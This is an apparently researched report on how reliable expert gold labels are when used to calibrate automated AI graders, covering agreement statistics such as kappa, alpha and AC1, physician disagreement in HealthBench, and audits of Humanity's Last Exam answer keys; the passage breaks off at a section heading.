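# Disagreement and Error in Expert Gold Labels Used to Calibrate Automated Graders

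## What gold labels are for and how their reliability is measured

An automated grader, also called a judge or a verifier, is a system, usually a language model, that scores the output of another model. Graders have become a common way to test AI on open-ended tasks, such as answering a patient's question, where many answers can be acceptable and paying a specialist to read every one would cost too much. Since a grader can be wrong, its developers compare its scores with the verdicts of human experts on a small collection of items. The expert verdicts treated as correct in this comparison are called gold labels, and the labelled items form the trusted set. But experts overlook things, hold outdated beliefs and disagree with one another, so anyone who relies on a trusted set needs some idea of how reliable its labels are.

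*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 79 Japanese health consultations, with 1,022 criteria for judging a chatbot's answers. In a consultation about acute chest pain, one criterion, worth nine points, is that the chatbot told the user to call 119, the Japanese number for an ambulance. The automated grader receives the conversation, the answer and this single criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a short explanation. To produce 997 gold labels, two physicians per consultation made the same kind of judgement by hand, and the research team, which included physicians, settled their disagreements. The grader then made more than 110,000 judgements in the main experiment, far more than the physicians could have covered.

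The check showed that all nine grader configurations the team tried were stricter than the physicians. The mildest lowered the average score for a consultation by about 0.05 and the strictest by about 0.22, on a scale where 1 is full marks. From the graders' output alone, the team could have seen that the configurations differed, but not which came closest to a physician's view.

Calibrating a grader means adjusting its prompt, threshold or scores, or correcting its results, so that they match a reference. (Probability calibration is narrower and means, for example, that about 80% of the statements to which a system assigns 80% confidence turn out true.) *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for a grader that assesses the news sources a chatbot cites. Two experts independently sort each source into one of six types, such as scholarly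 or journalistic, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. The developers run the grader on the same sources, find the standard on which it agrees least with the experts, revise it and run it again. They stop when agreement no longer improves or reaches the level between humans. They then test the grader on about 150 sources not used in the tuning, because a grader can fit the peculiarities of the items used to tune it.

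During this loop the labels stay fixed and only the grader changes. This prevents developers from changing the labels to make the grader look good, but it also means that a wrong gold label moves the grader towards the mistake during tuning and, during testing, counts against any grader that gets the item right. If 90% of the yes/no labels are right, a flawless grader will appear to be right 90% of the time. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that another panel of equally qualified people might have produced different targets. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) examined ratings of classroom teaching. After allowing for unreliable labels, he found that models that looked "super-human" by standard measures relied on spurious correlations and showed racial bias.

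### Three ways a label can mislead

A physician may mark the 119 criterion as "not met" for an answer that did contain the number, because they skimmed past it or clicked the wrong box. The same physician would probably correct this careless slip on a second look. A physician with a mistaken belief, such as one who judges blood pressure advice by an outdated guideline, will give the same wrong label every time. Slips and mistaken beliefs both produce label errors, which are wrong gold labels on items that have a right answer.

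An item is contested if competent, careful experts would still label it differently. In the chest-pain consultation, six of the 54 chatbot answers told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but left out the number 119. These answers fail the criterion if it is read literally, but a physician who cares mainly about whether the patient reaches a hospital could reasonably say they meet it. Rewording the criterion might resolve this dispute, but it would not resolve a dispute about how much risk a patient should take.

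In all of these cases, the only record is a "met" or "not met" in a spreadsheet. Hisada and colleagues found an example in HealthBench, the earlier benchmark of health conversations from which they adapted theirs. For a breastfeeding woman on an antidepressant, one criterion awarded seven points for suggesting that she split or skip doses if fatigue built up. Another deducted ten points for recommending such a change without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. The reviewers in Japan turned the reward into a penalty because stopping an antidepressant on one's own risks withdrawal and relapse. The physician who wrote the seven-point criterion may have held a mistaken belief, taken a defensible view of what a patient can manage alone, or simply made a slip, and the number doesn't show which. A slip is possible because the benchmark also contained plain sign errors, such as a penalty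 of eight points for sound instructions on what to do while waiting for an ambulance.

Telling slips, mistaken beliefs and contested items apart takes further observations. Asking the same expert again after a delay will remove many slips, and showing experts evidence and their colleagues' arguments will correct some mistaken beliefs. If experts still disagree after both steps, the item may well be contested. A second expert's label alone is not enough, because a mismatch could have any of these causes and two experts who agree may share the same mistaken belief. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, acknowledge that their multi-stage review of medical chatbot answers could not distinguish a wrong click or fatigue from true disagreement.

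Collecting a very large number of labels does not by itself separate momentary lapses from settled differences of opinion about particular cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, but each physician judged a given case only once. Both sources of disagreement are therefore combined in the residual, which made up 81.8% of the variance in the labels.

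### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Most trusted sets come with a figure for how often the experts agreed. The simplest is percent agreement, the number of items on which two raters gave the same label divided by the number of all items:

Pₒ = (items with matching labels) / (all items)

Its weakness is that some matches would occur even if the raters paid no attention to the items. Two people who each say "yes" 90% of the time, at random, will match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Researchers therefore usually report a chance-corrected measure as well, meaning one that counts only agreement beyond what the raters' label frequencies alone would produce. For two raters the standard choice is Cohen's kappa, which *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives as

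κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. To find it, one takes each category, multiplies the share of items that the first rater put there by the share that the second rater put there, and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when the raters match exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often than that.

The two Japanese physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items that were worded identically for both. Because 48.2% of the final gold labels were "met", chance agreement was close to 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.51, which means their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

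Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of labels on the same item that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if one pooled all the labels and paired them at random. With two categories, and n labels split into n₁ in one category and n₀ in the other, Dₑ = 2n₁n₀ / (n(n − 1)). The "n − 1" appears because a label cannot form a pair with itself. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. Cohen's kappa needs the same two raters throughout, whereas alpha, as *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* explains, works with any number of raters, with ordered or numerical scales, and with missing labels as long as each item has at least two.

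### When nearly all verdicts fall in one class

Cecil and Freedman had two medical experts judge each of 114 passages from chatbot answers, most of which had already received conflicting verdicts. The experts acted as adjudicators, reviewers who settle disputed labels. Both found an error in 90 passages, neither found one in 2, and they disagreed on the other 22. Their agreement rate was therefore (90 + 2) / 114, or 81%.

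To calculate alpha, we count labels instead of passages. Of the 228 labels, 202 are "error" (two for each of the 90 passages where both labels are "error" and one for each of the 22 where the labels differ) and 26 are "no error". Observed disagreement is 22 / 114 = 0.193. Expected disagreement is 2 × 202 × 26 / (228 × 227) = 0.203. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.193 / 0.203, or about 0.05.

The two figures are consistent. If the 202 "error" verdicts and 26 "no error" verdicts had been paired at random, the adjudicators would have agreed about 80% of the time, and they actually agreed 81% of the time. When one adjudicator gave a verdict of "no error", the other gave the same verdict in 4 of 26 cases, or 15%, which is only slightly above the 11% share of "no error" among all verdicts. Knowing one adjudicator's verdict therefore hardly helps in predicting the other's. If the 92 agreed passages had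 divided evenly, 46 with an error and 46 without, the same 22 disagreements would have given an alpha of 0.62.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes it to one outcome being much more common than the other, either because the items themselves are mostly of one kind or because at least one rater leans towards one verdict. These explanations have very different implications for anyone using the labels, and the results for the 114 passages fit both. Suppose that every passage contained an error and that each adjudicator independently recognised 89% of them. We would expect about 89 or 90 joint verdicts of "error", one or two of "no error" and 23 splits, which is almost exactly what happened. But two adjudicators who chose "error" 89% of the time without reading the passages would have produced the same counts.

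The 81% is a fair estimate of how often a second adjudicator would repeat the first's verdict on passages of this kind, but it is not evidence that either could tell a faulty passage from a sound one. With an alpha of 0.05, the data contain almost no sign of that ability, but they do not show that the adjudicators lacked it, because there were too few passages that anyone considered sound. The 95% confidence interval for alpha, from −0.12 to 0.27, does little to settle the question.

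A partial remedy is to report agreement separately for each class. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro-F1 for this reason. F1 for a class combines precision (the share of a rater's labels in that class that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's labels in that class that the rater reproduced). Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. With either adjudicator as the reference for the other, F1 on the 114 passages is 0.89 for "error" and 0.15 for "no error". The average is 0.52, and drawing labels blindly from the hat would give about 0.5. The Japanese physicians' labels are balanced, and their macro-F1 is 0.756, the same as their percent agreement.

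The agreement needed to meet a fixed alpha threshold also depends on the mix of items. Goldfarb and colleagues follow a common convention and require an alpha of at least 0.67. That takes about 83% agreement when labels are evenly divided, and about 93% when they are as lopsided as those on the 114 passages. Alpha can also vary widely between sets of items. When their experts judged whether a news outlet is state-controlled, alpha was 0.93 on the items used for tuning and 0.69 on the held-out items, where such outlets were rare. The second value is above the threshold, but its confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.83. Goldfarb and colleagues deliberately add extra examples of rare categories, which is probably the better approach where it is feasible, although the trusted set then no longer resembles the items the grader will be used on.

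### From agreement to accuracy

Developers ultimately want to know how often a label is right, and agreement between raters is at best indirect evidence of that. A rater's accuracy can be described by sensitivity, the share of truly good outputs the rater passes, and specificity, the share of truly bad outputs the rater fails. Calculating agreement from accuracy also requires an assumption about how raters' errors are related. This is usually conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, one rater's error doesn't change the probability of another's. Labels may still match very often under this assumption, because accurate raters all follow the truth. It only rules out a tendency for raters to make errors on the same items.

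Consider a yes/no item with a right answer, and two experts who are each right 90% of the time. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. If their errors are independent, the chance of agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Two rather good experts will thus disagree on almost one item in five. In general, for experts of equal accuracy a,

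A = a² + (1 − a)²

where A is the rate of agreement. One can also run this backwards, as a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2, provided the experts do better than a coin toss. (Experts who were right only 10% of the time would also agree on 82%.) For the Japanese physicians, 75.6% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 86%. On the same assumptions both would be wrong together on about 2% of items, and a review confined to disagreements would never find those.

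Two experts who are each 90% accurate can have very different values of kappa, depending on the items they label. In the next table, both experts are assumed to have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and to make errors independently.

| Share of outputs that are truly good | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 82% | 70% | 0.39 |
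| 99% | 82% | 81% | 0.07 |

The experts label equally well in every row. So when almost all the outputs in a trusted set are good, or almost all are bad, a low kappa is only weak evidence that the experts labelled them poorly. Kappas from different trusted sets are comparable only when the sets have a similar mix of good and bad outputs.

All of this depends on independent errors. Without that assumption the link becomes much looser. On every yes/no item where two experts split, exactly one of them is right; where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If c is the share of items on which both are wrong, their average accuracy is

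a = (1 + A) / 2 − c

For A = 82%, the average accuracy is 91% minus c. If the experts' errors are independent, c is 1%, which gives the same 90% as before. But c cannot be observed by comparing the two experts with each other. It could be anything from zero to 82%, so the average accuracy could be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

A shared error is a mistake that two raters, or a rater and a grader, make on the same item more often than conditional independence would allow. For example, two physicians may have trained under a guideline that has since changed. On 30% of the items the old guideline gives the wrong answer, and both follow it. On the other 70%, each is right 95% of the time, independently. They agree on 93% of all items, but each is right on only about 67%. This pair would appear more reliable than the experts above with 90% accuracy. Correcting for chance does not help, because kappa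 and alpha are calculated only from the labels. If both physicians say "yes" and "no" equally often, their kappa is 0.87. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists the inability to distinguish systematic bias from random effects among the drawbacks of alpha. Raters with different training can also share errors, because some items are hard for everyone. Any reader can easily miss a false phrase in a fluent and mostly correct paragraph.

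Two raters with the same weakness can agree often and still be inaccurate, even when their errors are strictly independent. Before any adjudication, Cecil and Freedman collected labels from a first group of annotators, and pairs of these annotators agreed on 85% of their verdicts. Measured against the labels that medical adjudicators later helped to settle, an individual annotator caught only 21% of the passages with errors. Roughly 40% of the passages contained an error by that reference, and it confirmed 87% of the annotator's flags, which implies that the annotator correctly passed about 98% of the error-free passages. Two annotators with these rates and fully independent errors would agree on about 84% of passages, so the observed 85% is hardly evidence that their errors were correlated. Those agreements would include about a quarter of all passages, on which both would have missed a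 real error.

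## How often experts agree and why they differ

Even when physicians agree that a behaviour matters, they often disagree about whether an answer shows it. Evidence for this comes from the benchmark HealthBench. Most of its more than 48,000 criteria were written for a single conversation, but 34 describe critical behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a ready-to-run version of the benchmark. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made using these 34 criteria. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer judged on one criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

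The original HealthBench report put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, which seems too low if they split on only 22.5% of cases. In the seven groups of conversations that Borgohain and Mariathas compare, physicians split on 19% to 30% of cases and were unanimous on the other 70% to 81%. The 55% to 75% range is probably macro-F1, which Borgohain and Mariathas give as 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. Macro-F1 is lower because it gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, although physicians answered "met" 77% of the time. If two physicians who each answer "met" at that rate agree on 78% of cases, which is roughly the rate for pairs in this data, F1 is 0.86 for "met" and 0.52 for "not met", for a macro-F1 of 0.69. When one of them finds that an answer fails a criterion, the other agrees only about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha for such a pair would be about 0.38.

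Physicians' disagreement rate varied modestly by conversation theme. They disagreed most often on conversations that test whether a chatbot asks for missing information (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%), and least often on conversations that test whether it hedges appropriately (19.2%).

Physicians also disagree when they diagnose patients, not only when they grade chatbots. In a 2015 study of breast biopsies by Elmore and colleagues, which Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% for atypia, the borderline category of abnormal cells. Concordance in such studies usually means a match with a reference diagnosis, so it is closer to accuracy than to agreement between two colleagues. The field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, covered 23 diagnoses. The lowest kappas were below 0.20 and the highest were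 between 0.60 and 0.79. Kappa for major depression was 0.28, although clinicians had structured criteria to follow. The trials compared two assessments of the same patient, so changes in how patients described their symptoms could also have lowered kappa.

### Checkable answers and matters of judgement

Experts should agree more when they can check an answer against a fixed reference. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on exam-style engineering problems for which a program computes the right answer and every intermediate quantity. Two engineering experts read each of 144 verdicts on final answers and 97 rulings on whether a solution had reached a given intermediate quantity. In *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded AI solutions to research-level problems, and 43 questions were graded more than once, giving 144 pairs of judgements. *GDPval* (Patwardhan,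 Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to rank pieces of work, such as documents and spreadsheets, without telling them who or what had produced each one.

| What the experts judged | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an engineering answer is right | Gull and colleagues | 97% |
| Whether a mathematical solution reaches the right end result | *IMProofBench* | 93.7% |
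| Whether an engineering solution reaches an intermediate quantity | Gull and colleagues | 88% |
| Whether a health answer meets a criterion | Borgohain and Mariathas | about 78% |
| Which piece of professional work is better | Patwardhan and colleagues | 71% |
| Whether a mathematical solution contains faulty logic | *IMProofBench* | 66.7% |

The ranking fits the expectation, but the studies differ in their raters, their materials and the answers they allowed. For example, the mathematicians could choose "not sure", and the professionals could call a tie. Comparisons within one study are safer because the same people judged the same outputs. In *IMProofBench*, agreement is 27 percentage points lower on the logic than on the end result. Gull and colleagues had three experts per branch of engineering label 300 solutions in full. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was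 0.966 for final answers, 0.880 for intermediate quantities and 0.781 for individual steps.

Low agreement on the logic of a proof can reflect gaps in graders' knowledge rather than differences in taste. *IMProofBench* inspected the discrepancies and found that the second grader had sometimes rejected a proof because they didn't know that a theorem it cited exists and applies. The first grader, who usually knew the question's field better, would have been less likely to make these label errors. A grader who makes such an error may also feel quite certain. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain, but this reflects their confidence and is weak evidence of whether a colleague would have agreed.

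Professional work often has no single correct answer for experts to agree on. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their experts considered structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness. Comparisons took more than an hour on average, so haste is unlikely to be the main reason the experts disagreed 29% of the time. Some pairs were probably close in quality, and two experts could disagree on such a pair without either misjudging it.

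Experts can also disagree about the criteria before they grade anything. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders given the same business case and reference solution wrote their own marking schemes. The schemes averaged 10.7 criteria, and two schemes for the same case typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria. A trusted set built on a single scheme hides this disagreement because every rater applies the criteria that one expert chose.

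Agreement among legal experts varies widely. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts read each excerpt from the technical documentation of an AI system and judged whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. Their alpha was 0.651, just below the conventional minimum of 0.67, even though they had attended a training session on the relevant articles. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five annotators judged whether a simplified legal text kept its legal meaning. They agreed on only 26% of items, with an alpha of 0.10.

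Experts can also agree closely on judgments that cannot be verified the way a calculation can. For *iRULER* (2026), two writing tutors from a university language centre scored essays with an alpha of at least 0.80 on every criterion and 0.96 on the total score. Both tutors had years of experience with this kind of marking scheme and may have learned to apply it in the same way. Goldfarb and colleagues similarly obtained an alpha of 0.83 on held-out items when their two experts sorted sources by type under shared editorial standards. A shared convention can evidently produce high agreement in such cases, but that agreement does not show that the convention is a good one.

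### Figures that cannot be compared

Many published agreement figures cannot go into the table above because they measure different things. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10, and their scores differed by 1.95 points on average. The Pearson correlation between their scores averaged 0.70, but weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones, averaged 0.49. Correlation ignores constant differences in severity. If one examiner always gave two points less than another, their correlation would still be 1.

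Exact agreement on a points scale is also a strict measure. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two expert graders gave the same mark to only 32.3% of 65 answers. Exact agreement was higher on the research problems in *IMProofBench* because graders had fewer marks to choose from. On its four-point progress scale, they matched exactly in 56.2% of comparisons and came within one point in 89.6%.

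For numerical scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. It falls when raters disagree more, but also when the items are more alike. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored about 75 software "skills" for medical research agents and reached an ICC of 0.30, with an average gap of 13.8 points. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated analyses of lung cancer data, and the ICC was −0.15. A negative ICC can arise in a small sample when the raters' differences are large compared with the differences in quality between the analyses, so it does not mean that the experts held opposite views. The experts differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39 points by which the skills appeared to improve the analyses. Averaging over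 many outputs could still reveal an effect of that size, but this sample was too small to do so with any confidence.

Agreement statistics are most confusing when most labels fall into one category. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether a model's reasoning about human-rights cases contained the required steps. They agreed 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.14. In *LP-Eval* (2026), a final-year law student and a researcher with a law doctorate rated legal propositions, also mostly favourably, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.96. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, so the gap between 0.14 and 0.96 does not show that the *LP-Eval* pair was far more reliable. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) likewise reports values of at least 0.93 for two annotators, using AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales.

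Kappa and AC1 can diverge widely on identical labels, as an example from Gull and colleagues shows. Three experts reviewed 30 templates for electrical engineering problems. They unanimously approved 27 and split on the other three, with five rejections among 90 decisions. Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time. Expected chance agreement is 89.5% under kappa's formula, which gives a kappa of 0.365, but 10.5% under AC1's, which gives an AC1 of about 0.93. AC1 is high mostly because raw agreement was high, while kappa is low mostly because there were so few rejections. Neither value establishes that the experts would recognise a bad template. A separate test in the same study provides better evidence of that. Gull and colleagues hid four deliberately faulty templates in each branch, and every expert rejected all four in their own branch.

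### Where the variation in HealthBench labels lies

Agreement figures show how much experts differ but not why. To investigate why, Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance of the HealthBench labels into parts. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and fitted a model that predicts each label from the overall average, an adjustment for the physician and an adjustment for the criterion. The residual is the label minus the prediction. Suppose a lenient physician applies an easily met criterion. The overall average is 0.76, the physician might add 0.07 and the criterion 0.17, so the model predicts about 1. If the physician answers "not met", the residual is about −1.

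| Component | Variance | Share of total | Typical size of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 7 percentage points |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 17 percentage points |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% | |

The typical sizes are standard deviations, the square roots of the variances. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would answer "met" about 7 percentage points more often. Physicians therefore do differ in general strictness, but the effect is small, and the choice of criterion matters more.

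The 81.8% includes differences in answer quality as well as disagreement over particular cases, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the quality of the answer. If two physicians both mark a poor answer "not met" on a criterion that most answers meet, their shared verdict goes into the residual even though they agree. Borgohain and Mariathas nevertheless interpret the 81.8% as the share of variance due to disagreement over particular cases.

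A rough calculation separates the two. For labels coded 0 and 1, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs of labels differ. Pairs differ about 22% of the time, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. The remaining 0.07 comes from differences between cases that the physicians agree on. Differences between criteria can account for at most 0.03 of this, so at least 0.04, more than a quarter of the residual, must come from answers the physicians agreed were better or worse than usual. Disagreement over particular cases is still the largest part of the variance, but its share is closer to three fifths than to four fifths.

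### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Borgohain and Mariathas take their terms from *Noise* (2021), a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein on unwanted variation in professional judgement. Level noise is a consistent difference in severity, such as one physician being stricter than colleagues about everything. Pattern noise is a person's stable reaction to particular kinds of case. A physician who has worked in an emergency department may insist that an answer about chest pain give the ambulance number, but be lenient about diet advice. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who might pass an answer on Monday and fail it on Thursday because they were tired or noticed a different sentence.

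These categories do not correspond to the distinction between label errors and contested items. A careless slip is occasion noise, but pattern noise includes both a mistaken belief about one drug and a defensible view about how much risk a patient should take. We could therefore measure pattern noise perfectly and still not know which labels are wrong.

The physician component in the table corresponds to level noise. Pattern and occasion noise both end up in the residual, and the HealthBench data cannot separate them. Suppose one physician marks a case "met" and another marks it "not met". The difference is pattern noise if each would repeat their verdict next month, and occasion noise if both find the case so close that each would answer "met" half the time. One label from each physician is not enough to tell which it is. Since 94.1% of cases have exactly two raters, a split usually leaves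 no majority to show whose verdict was unusual.

More raters would reveal the majority opinion but would not solve the main problem, which is distinguishing firm disagreement from indecision. A hundred physicians with fixed, evenly divided opinions could produce the same 50–50 split as a hundred who were all wavering. Researchers need repeat judgements by the same physician to tell the two apart, and the HealthBench data have none.

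Evidence from other fields suggests that occasion noise, the inconsistency in one expert's judgments of the same case at different times, can be large. When Jackson and colleagues (2017) had pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, they agreed with themselves on only 53% of atypia cases. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest on this basis that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the HealthBench residual, but this is a guess based on one of the hardest categories in pathology. In engineering, Gull and colleagues had each of their fifteen experts relabel seven solutions without seeing their earlier labels, and kappa between the two passes was 0.828. If that figure mainly reflects labels on individual steps, the experts were only slightly more consistent with themselves than with one another (0.781), and much of the apparent disagreement between experts would come from individual experts'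 inconsistency.

### Testing the explanations

Missing information is the best-supported cause of disagreement in the HealthBench data. Physicians had already sorted the conversations in 8,526 cases by uncertainty, using a separate group process. Some conversations lacked context or contained ambiguous phrasing, which more information could have resolved. Others involved only medical questions that would remain uncertain even with full information about the patient.

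| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Some missing context or ambiguity | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a split with those in the reference group. For missing context, it is (0.280 / 0.720) / (0.132 / 0.868), or about 2.55. Genuine uncertainty had no clear effect on the odds of a split, though the interval allows a modest effect in either direction. The physicians were judging the chatbot's answer, not making a diagnosis, so two who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty, and that it did.

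Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement (a pseudo-R² of 3.4%). Physicians agree in 72% of cases where the conversation lacks context, so knowing that context is missing does not let us predict whether they will split on a given answer. But the low pseudo-R² is a poor guide to how much removing the problem would reduce disagreement. If the split rate in the third group fell from 28.0% to 13.2%, the number of split cases would fall from about 1,640 to about 1,130, a reduction of nearly a third.

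That calculation is a best case, since it assumes that missing context causes the whole difference. Conversations without enough context may also be harder for other reasons, or come with criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the chatbot asked the right question. A second set of tags shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked sufficient context and 25.8% of cases where it had enough, an odds ratio of 1.56.

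Another explanation is that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the ones in between. Borgohain and Mariathas use the share of "met" labels as a measure of quality and find that disagreement follows an inverted U as that share rises. Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If two physicians each independently answer "met" with probability p, they will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50%, 18% when p is 90%, and zero when p is 0% or 100%. Raters who ignored the answers and labelled them at random, with p varying from answer to answer, would produce the same curve.

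When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each case from its own quality score, the relationship held but explained only 3.0% of the variance instead of 8.3%. They acknowledge that some mechanical connection may remain. The published rates support the claim better for high-quality answers than for low-quality ones. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where more than 94% of labels were "met", but on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half were. The second group is broad and mixes bad answers with middling ones.

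A difficult boundary between categories is still a plausible reason for disagreement. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026), two annotators, who were not necessarily experts, judged whether a chatbot had held its position, partly given way or given way completely. They chose opposite extremes for only two of the 30 items (6.7%), and most of their disagreements involved the middle category. However, any scale with a middle category will produce some of this pattern, and 30 items is a small sample.

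Other possible explanations accounted for less of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more often in some medical specialties than in others, but none of the 300 pairwise comparisons between specialties was significant after correction. Physicians judging within their own specialty agreed no more often, but this test was weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received. Criteria with more evaluative language attracted more disagreement, but the wording, together with the length of the criterion and the answer, explained only 1.2% of it.

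Software also could not reliably pick out the disputed cases in advance. A model using simple features such as word counts ranked a split case above a unanimous one 58% of the time, and models using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance. By contrast, Raghu and colleagues (2019) reached 78% when predicting disagreement over eye images graded for diabetic damage. Developers who want to send only the doubtful health answers to extra reviewers would therefore have to collect labels first to find them.

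### Criteria, context and outlying raters

In the variance decomposition, the criterion accounts for 15.8% of the variance in whether an answer passes, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree. No small group of bad criteria therefore causes most of the disagreements. More precise criteria might still reduce disagreement, but the decomposition covers only 34 existing criteria, all general enough to apply across many conversations, and nobody tested more precise versions of them.

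Physicians may also read the same criterion differently. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician an individual adjustment for each criterion, the criterion component of the variance shrank by half. If that half reflects personal readings, they account for about 8% of the variance in labels, more than three times the share from general leniency. The obvious remedy would be to give physicians worked examples and discuss the wording with them before labelling starts.

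There is little direct evidence on whether changing the task improves agreement, but it suggests that the benefit depends on what experts judge. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), two legal experts scored answers on a five-point scale, and also scored them piece by piece after software had divided them. Agreement on correctness was 11% higher with the second method. Agreement on relevance remained low, presumably because dividing an answer does not settle what a lawyer would consider relevant. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to criteria brought automated graders closer to human raters in some domains, but this doesn't show that the humans would agree more with one another.

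Adding context to the cases looks more promising, but some HealthBench conversations omit information on purpose, to test whether the chatbot asks for it. Supplying the patient's age or medication would make the answer easier to judge, but the chatbot would no longer need to ask. In such cases it would be better to leave the conversation unchanged and tell the physicians which missing facts matter and what counts as asking for them. Where the omission is accidental, developers can add the missing information before anyone labels the item.

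Removing outlying raters barely reduces disagreement in HealthBench. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the overall disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. The variance in the table implies that even making all 186 physicians equally lenient would only lower the rate at which pairs disagree from about 22% to about 21%.

In a small panel, one or two people can have a much larger effect on measured agreement. The low alpha in *JUDGEBERT* arose largely because two of the five annotators regularly disagreed with the other three. Dropping those two would raise alpha, but the labels alone cannot show whether they misunderstood the task or noticed changes in legal meaning that the majority missed. Before removing anyone, the developers would need to ask the two for their reasons and check a sample of the disputed texts.

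## Wrong answers that expert review let through

Disagreement among experts is visible in the labels, but when one expert supplies a wrong answer and others approve it, the mistake can stay hidden until somebody rechecks the item. In 2025 and 2026, auditors rechecked several well-known benchmarks that experts had reviewed before release and found far more faulty items than one would expect in a reviewed set.

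Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the most thoroughly audited of them. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), who present it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe it as 2,500 difficult questions in subjects from mathematics to classics, with short, checkable answers. The gold label for each question is its answer key. An automated grader, the language model o3-mini, compares a model's answer with the key and is instructed not to solve the problem itself or argue for any other answer. This keeps the grading consistent, but when the key is wrong, the grader is likely to mark a correct answer wrong.

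### The original review of Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. On exact-answer questions, every model's answer had to differ from the contributor's. On multiple-choice questions, one model could match the contributor's answer, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test and went to human reviewers.

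The reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields. Each question received one to three first-round reviews, mainly to help the contributor improve it, and organisers and expert reviewers then chose the final set. Because many questions were so specialised, reviewers "were not expected to verify the full accuracy" of the solutions and concentrated on whether each question met the guidelines. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's news report *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. That is rarely enough time to confirm a research-level result unless the reviewer already knows it, so their approval was weak evidence that the listed answer was correct.

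### The chemistry and biology questions

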